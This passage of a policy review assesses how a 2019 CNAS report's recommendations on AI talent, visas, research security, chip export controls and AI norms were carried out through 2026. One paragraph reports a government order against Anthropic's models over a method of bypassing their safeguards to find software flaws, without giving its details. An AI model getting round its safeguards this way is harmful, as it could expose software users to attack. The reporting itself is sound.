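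Courts have disagreed about whether the president can impose the fee. On 23 December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it, ruling that Congress had given the president "broad statutory authority" (Center for Immigration Studies, *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce’s Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar*). On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the fee exceeded that authority and usurped Congress's power over immigration and taxes. By 12 June that ruling was on hold while an appeals court considered it (University of Michigan International Center, 2026).

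On 24 July the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling any longer, which left the fee unenforceable, according to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). In September, Trump nevertheless extended the order until 21 September 2027, while appeals in both cases were still pending.

The administration has proposed a second fee that relies on a different legal argument. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap, and justifies this as a way to recover the cost of running the immigration system. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, they would pay about $8.8 billion a year. This version would cover foreign students graduating from American universities, the people CNAS most wanted to keep. It would be hardest on start-ups, for which CNAS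 had wanted to reserve visas.

A rule from DHS (2025), in effect since 27 February 2026, replaced the equal-chance H-1B visa lottery with one weighted by pay. The government sorts each job into one of four wage levels for its occupation and area. A worker at the top level gets four entries in the draw, and one at the bottom gets a single entry. This may help senior AI engineers, but it reduces the odds for new graduates, who usually start near the bottom.

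In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising the minimum pay for entry-level H-1B jobs from about the 17th percentile of local wages to the 34th. Large technology companies have filed far fewer applications, according to a Congressional Research Service assessment described in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). But employers still filled the visa cap, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Recent H1B Actions* (2026). Some of the work may move abroad. Reuters reported that Alphabet and other heavy users of the visa were expanding in India.

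CNAS had also defended OPT against members of Congress who wanted to end it, calling the programme the country's largest source of temporary skilled immigrants, with 172,000 permits for science and technology students in 2016. The programme survives, but a rule published in July 2026 replaced open-ended student stays with fixed end dates. Many graduates will now need an extension of stay as well as a work permit. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warned of late starts and gaps in employment.

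Homeland Security is also reviewing whether the programme serves American workers and national security, according to The PIE News' *US launches re-evaluation of OPT* (2026). In response, a Democrat and a Republican from California introduced a bill in April to write the programme into law, as described in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Trump is threatening international students* (2026).

### The cost of stolen technology

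CNAS wanted to bring in more foreign researchers while stopping the few who might be collecting technology for another government, chiefly China's. It cited the US Trade Representative's estimate that trade secret theft costs up to $600 billion a year.

The source in its footnote does not support that description. The IP Commission, a private group, estimated in 2017 that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets together cost the economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. Its range for trade secrets alone was $180 billion to $540 billion. The commission got that range by assuming that losses came to between 1 and 3 percent of an $18 trillion economy, not by adding up known thefts.

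CNAS added that the $600 billion excluded another $400 billion a year lost to economic espionage through hacking. The two figures almost certainly overlap, because hackers steal trade secrets. Neither is specific to AI. Technology theft is a serious problem, but readers cannot tell from these figures how much a given visa rule or cyber programme would save.

### Screening Chinese researchers

Immigration law already let consular officers refuse a visa if they had reasonable grounds to believe an applicant was coming to spy or to break export laws. CNAS wanted to let them refuse visas on weaker evidence. Its suggested risk indicators were funding from the Chinese government or military, and very specific research interests related to defence technology. It also supported two bills, neither of which became law. One targeted researchers with Chinese military backing, and the other would have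 required background checks for sensitive projects.

This kind of screening flags many innocent people because spies are rare. CNAS cited an Australian estimate that China had sent 500 military scientists to the United States since 2007, or about 40 a year. If 40 of 20,000 new Chinese graduate students in a year were military scientists, and the indicators flagged 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else, officials would stop 36 military scientists and about 1,000 ordinary students.

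Wrongly turning away Chinese students makes it harder for the United States to recruit talent. CNAS reported that nearly 87 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States between 2005 and 2015 planned to stay, so most of those turned away would probably have worked for American employers.

CNAS saw the danger of racial profiling and proposed that the government teach universities about spies' methods and the technologies they want, instead of treating Chinese students as suspects. That is sensible advice for campuses, but it fits badly with the visa proposal, because the Chinese government pays for many ordinary scholarships and a student's source of funding is weak evidence of whether she is a spy.

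The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, showed how efforts to guard against espionage can go wrong. It led to failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese descent, and the department ended it after concluding that it had created a perception of bias.

In May 2020, five months after the report, Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy. Under that policy, civilian research serves the armed forces. Officials can refuse applicants for having studied at such an institution, without evidence of wrongdoing. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. CSET estimated that the rule, which Biden left in place, could keep out between 3,000 and 5,000 graduate students a year.

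The second Trump administration has been inconsistent about Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" their visas, including those of students in critical fields. In August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

### Universities and small firms

From 2005 until February 2018, the FBI had an advisory board where university leaders and security officials discussed espionage. After the FBI closed it, fifteen education associations asked for something similar. CNAS wanted the FBI to restore the board and wanted the State Department to train researchers to recognise suspicious partnerships. It quoted a Chinese military researcher who said foreigners could be asked to write an algorithm without learning its purpose.

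On 20 December 2019, three days after the report came out, President Trump signed the defence act for fiscal 2020, which contained the main response to espionage. Section 1746 created a working group of federal agencies on research security and a roundtable at the National Academies where scientists, universities, intelligence agencies and law enforcement could meet. The section grew out of the research security bill that CNAS had endorsed, but the report was published too late to have caused it. In 2024 NSF committed $67 million over five years to a centre that helps universities judge the risks of foreign partnerships.

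Small companies got less help. CNAS asked Congress for more money to help those working on critical technologies defend themselves against hackers, and suggested expanding two Homeland Security programmes. The National Security Agency now offers free protection to defence contractors, which covers some of the firms CNAS wanted to help. In 2022 the Small Business Administration gave three states a total of $3 million to help local firms with cybersecurity. Homeland Security's cyber agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

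### Hiring AI specialists for the government

CNAS also wanted agencies to recruit AI specialists, train officials who buy or oversee AI, and make it easier to move between government and industry. One model was the US Digital Service, which brought technologists into government for short tours. CNAS also asked that agencies be able to rehire former employees at any level they were qualified for, without a new hiring competition. The government's personnel office adopted a very similar rule in June 2021.

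Congress ordered AI training for procurement staff in 2022. The following year Biden began an "AI talent surge", which had brought in more than 200 people by mid-2024. In early 2025 the Trump administration made the Digital Service the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team and dismissed thousands of recently hired federal workers, including some of the new AI staff. That December, seeking to replace staff the government had recently lost, it announced the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years each. These terms are similar to the short tours CNAS recommended.

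### Verdicts on eight recommendations

| Recommendation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI and science education | Partly adopted | A White House task force and grant priorities, but not the $4 billion |
| Higher H-1B cap, none for advanced degrees | Reversed | Congress left the cap at 85,000, and the administration tried to add a $100,000 fee, which courts have blocked |
| AI specialists on Schedule A | Not adopted | The Labor Department asked for comments in 2023 but did not change the list |
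| Ten-year F-prime visa | Not adopted | Congress created nothing like it |
| Cyber defence for small firms | Partly adopted | Free help for defence contractors and small grants, followed by staff cuts |
| Visa screening by risk indicators | Adopted | Proclamation 10043 allows refusals based on institutional ties, though without the law CNAS wanted |
| Cooperation with universities | Adopted | Section 1746 created a forum like the FBI's old board, in a law already close to signature |
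| Government hiring and training | Partly adopted | New hiring routes and training, with heavy losses of staff in 2025 |

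## Chips, export controls and international norms

### Restrict the machines, sell the chips

CNAS wanted the United States to keep selling most chips to China but withhold the equipment used to make them. It called for the United States and its allies to agree on "broad restrictions" on this equipment, but thought controls on chips should be "rare and targeted". Its example of a justified chip control was the action against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and a few firms with links to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports.

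China depended on imported chips and needed foreign equipment to replace them with domestic ones. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the equipment market. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on chips. CNAS therefore saw China's wish to make its own chips as a source of American leverage, since China would have to keep buying chips abroad if it could not build advanced factories.

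For many types of chipmaking machine, an American ban alone would have achieved little. A Chinese factory that could not buy an etching machine from Lam Research in California might buy one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Lam would lose the sale, and the factory would only be delayed. CNAS therefore wanted the Commerce and State Departments to bring the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Singapore into the controls.

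The most important single control on chip equipment predates the report. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. Reuters reported in January 2020, in a story cited by CNAS (2025), that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch hard to cancel the sale.

A ban on chipmaking machines limits the chips that China can make in several years, but it doesn't restrict the imported chips that Chinese companies use to train AI now. CNAS relied on the Entity List to keep imported chips from the Chinese military, which is difficult when a civilian buyer can resell them or share computing time.

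CNAS considered the main commercial objection to export controls. Sales to Chinese factories had accounted for much of the equipment industry's recent growth, and American toolmakers paid for research with profits from those sales. In response, CNAS proposed more federal research on chip design, manufacturing and packaging, along with factory subsidies that would bring toolmakers new orders at home.

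In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch (2024) argues that controls weaken American technology by leading China to develop its own tools and buy from other countries. American toolmakers did better in the first few years than this argument suggests. Applied Materials made 37 percent of its sales in China in fiscal 2024, as Chinese factories hurried to buy the tools that were still legal, and its research spending rose from about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2019 to $3.2 billion. But some of those sales were probably stockpiling, and they will be harder to sustain as Chinese toolmakers improve.

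### Factories at home and with allies

The Pentagon had a more immediate problem with its chip supply. Its Trusted Foundry programme certified factories as secure, and IBM's certified factories made most of the Pentagon's leading-edge custom chips. Those factories lost their eligibility when IBM sold them to GlobalFoundries, which was based in the United States but owned by Abu Dhabi. The Pentagon had no real alternative, so it signed a seven-year contract with GlobalFoundries anyway.

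CNAS proposed that the government pay to retool suitable American-owned chip factories, since a new advanced factory could cost $20 billion and some needed new equipment every two or three years. The government would also partner with companies to design, make, package and test trusted chips, because the military bought too few to support its own factory. CNAS also proposed that the United States and its allies share the cost of new factories through an international consortium.

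The consortium's proposed members were the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, the leaders in chipmaking equipment. CNAS did not name Taiwan or South Korea, home to the most advanced contract chipmakers, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. CNAS pointed out that Taiwan had over 70 percent of contract manufacturing and was a possible site of conflict, so leaving it out makes some sense if the purpose was to depend on it less. But running a chip factory is a different business from selling equipment to one, and the consortium would have lacked the two companies that were best at running them.

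Congress chose a national subsidy through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research and a 25 percent tax credit that Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The first award, announced in December 2023, was about $35 million for BAE Systems to modernise a New Hampshire plant that makes chips for military aircraft. This was very close to what CNAS had in mind, but most of the money went to much larger projects. TSMC won $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then expected its Arizona factories to cost, and Samsung won $4.7 billion.

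The results have been mixed. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, although the first AI chips from the site had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel has delayed its Ohio factories until at least 2030. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Those grants included money for Secure Enclave, a programme worth up to $3 billion to make trusted chips for the military, which is the sort of partnership CNAS proposed. Research has fared worse than manufacturing, with Commerce taking back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that was going to run a national chip research centre.

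Allied governments have coordinated without pooling their money. Japan subsidised its own factories, including one run by TSMC. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement on secure supply chains for chips and AI. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* describes Pax Silica as one of two programmes that will finance strategic projects. That financing could eventually pay for shared factories, but Pax Silica is not the consortium CNAS described.

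### From machines to chips

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips. The equipment rules followed the CNAS plan fairly closely, but the chip rules departed from it by applying to every buyer in China.

The United States also imposed its controls before persuading its allies to follow. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, followed in September. For nine to eleven months, American toolmakers faced limits that their closest rivals did not. American Action Forum considers the work with these two countries central to the effort since 2022. South Korea and Singapore, the other partners on CNAS's list, did not adopt matching rules at that time.

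The original chip rule was easy to design around. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so Nvidia cut the chip's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. The Commerce Department concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a think tank report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and covered many more chips and machines.

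Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker processor with fast memory, to fit the new limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the second Trump administration stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing performance, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government.

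A January 2026 rule required exporters to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" shipments had gone out (Shepardson and Freifeld).

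In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

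These sales seem to follow the 2019 advice only in part. Supporters argue, much as CNAS did, that China should stay dependent on American products. But in 2019 CNAS wanted most chip sales to continue with an exception for military-linked companies, and the approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

The administration tightened the rules on rented computing while it was approving direct sales. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's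 speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than in the clusters that train leading models.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because the chips might be diverted to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. CNAS had wanted Singapore, among other countries, as a partner in controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

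### How CNAS changed its advice

CNAS researchers have since moved far from "rare and targeted" controls. By July 2025, CNAS (2025) expected chip controls to increasingly hold China back and widen the American lead, but warned against complacency. Much of its later work is about closing gaps in the rules.

One gap concerns older lithography machines. These machines cannot print very fine detail in one pass, but a factory can use them to print a layer of a chip in several passes, a process called multipatterning. Each pass takes time and has to line up with the others, so output falls and more chips fail. CNAS (2025) warned that China could still make enough chips this way to speed up its AI progress.

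The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban selling or servicing these machines and other critical tools for advanced Chinese factories. Allies would have to match the American rules or face unilateral action, according to CNAS (2026). In 2019 CNAS proposed working "in concert with allies and partners" and did not mention penalties for those that refused.

There are good reasons for the change. The 2019 report came out before ChatGPT and before companies were spending billions of dollars on chips to train models. Once computing power mattered that much, it was hard to justify withholding chipmaking equipment from China while selling it the best chips. But chip controls also sent customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia to Huawei, giving it a stronger reason to build the Chinese chip industry that CNAS had wanted to prevent.

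### Export controls on AI models

In its chapter on espionage, CNAS wrote that "export controls may not be suitable for AI software". It gave no reason, but software is hard to control because it costs almost nothing to copy and researchers publish much of their work.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports to most of the world and added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

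On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials were worried about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, which users might exploit to find software flaws. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and that rival models could find the same flaws. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem and the government's evidence is not public. Anthropic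 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests a likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. An order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

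Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, but other companies had taken notice. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of another order makes the government's "voluntary" framework for new models compulsory in practice, but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework is unpublished and nobody outside the process knows which models it covers.

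CNAS was partly right about software. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have most clearly affected manufacturing. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that they have kept EUV machines out of China and that Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry does. It also finds that Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, are using older lithography machines to get around part of the problem.

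China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the ban will have kept China from making chips with EUV for about a decade after 2019, a considerable but temporary success.

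Smuggling has weakened the chip controls, though nobody knows by how much. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites a much higher figure of over a million downgraded Nvidia chips arriving through grey markets since October 2022. That figure should be treated with caution, because Nvidia sold many of its downgraded chips to China legally. CSIS also says that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, some of Huawei's apparent success at making AI chips was due to Taiwanese manufacturing.

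Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the export controls. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, as of 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with published weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Critics can cite this as evidence that the controls have failed. Phenomenal World (2025) had already argued that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

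A three-month gap is compatible with either view, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Chinese companies have also trained on chips they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad, so the gap partly reflects how well the controls were enforced. Factors other than chips affect the gap too. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford.

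The controls may limit how many people can use a model more than they limit how good the best one is. A company with limited computing power can put most of it into one strong model and then struggle to run that model for millions of customers. The American Enterprise Institute sees such a shortage of computing power in China. Better evidence of the controls' effects would therefore include how much computing power Chinese companies have, what they pay for it and how many users they turn away.

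### Norms and surveillance

CNAS wanted the United States to lead in setting rules for the use of AI, beginning with the ethics principles that a Pentagon advisory board had proposed in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For example, people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board's work was well under way before the CNAS report, so the report probably made little difference.

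Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the report, later directed the Pentagon office that helped develop a political declaration on responsible military AI. The United States launched the declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed it. The United States also sponsored the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in 2024.

The US government has since become less interested in shared rules. In February 2026 it declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, though 35 countries did. The same month the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that suppliers should allow any lawful use. These actions make the United States a less convincing advocate of restraint, though they do not repeal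 the 2020 principles.

In response to surveillance in Xinjiang, CNAS recommended more sanctions and an update to a 1990 law restricting exports of police equipment to China, so that it would cover facial, voice and gait recognition. The first Trump administration had already put eight Chinese technology companies on the Entity List in October 2019, and both it and the Biden administration later added more. In July 2020 the Treasury sanctioned senior Xinjiang officials under the Global Magnitsky Act, the human rights law that CNAS had recommended using.

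CNAS had also said that Americans should not be able to invest in SenseTime, a facial recognition company. In December 2021, the Treasury barred them from buying its shares, under an executive order rather than the new law CNAS wanted. Congress did not update the 1990 law. Commerce proposed specific export controls on facial recognition systems in July 2024 but had not completed them when Biden left office. A Chinese company that is not on the sanctions lists may therefore still be able to buy American components for a surveillance system.

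### Verdicts on seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls with allies | Adopted | American, Japanese and Dutch rules by 2023, with gaps for older machines; the advice to keep chip controls rare did not survive |
| Retooling American factories | Adopted | The CHIPS and Science Act paid for modernisation and, on a much larger scale, new factories |
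| Trusted chip supply through partnerships | Adopted | Secure Enclave funds military chipmaking at Intel |
| Allied factory consortium | Not adopted | Governments signed supply-chain agreements but subsidised factories separately |
| Leading on norms for AI use | Partly adopted | Pentagon principles in 2020 and a military declaration in 2023, followed by less interest in shared limits |
| Norms with allies | Partly adopted | Several joint declarations, but the United States declined to sign the 2026 one on military AI |
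| Human rights export controls | Partly adopted | More sanctions and an investment ban on SenseTime, but no update to the 1990 law |
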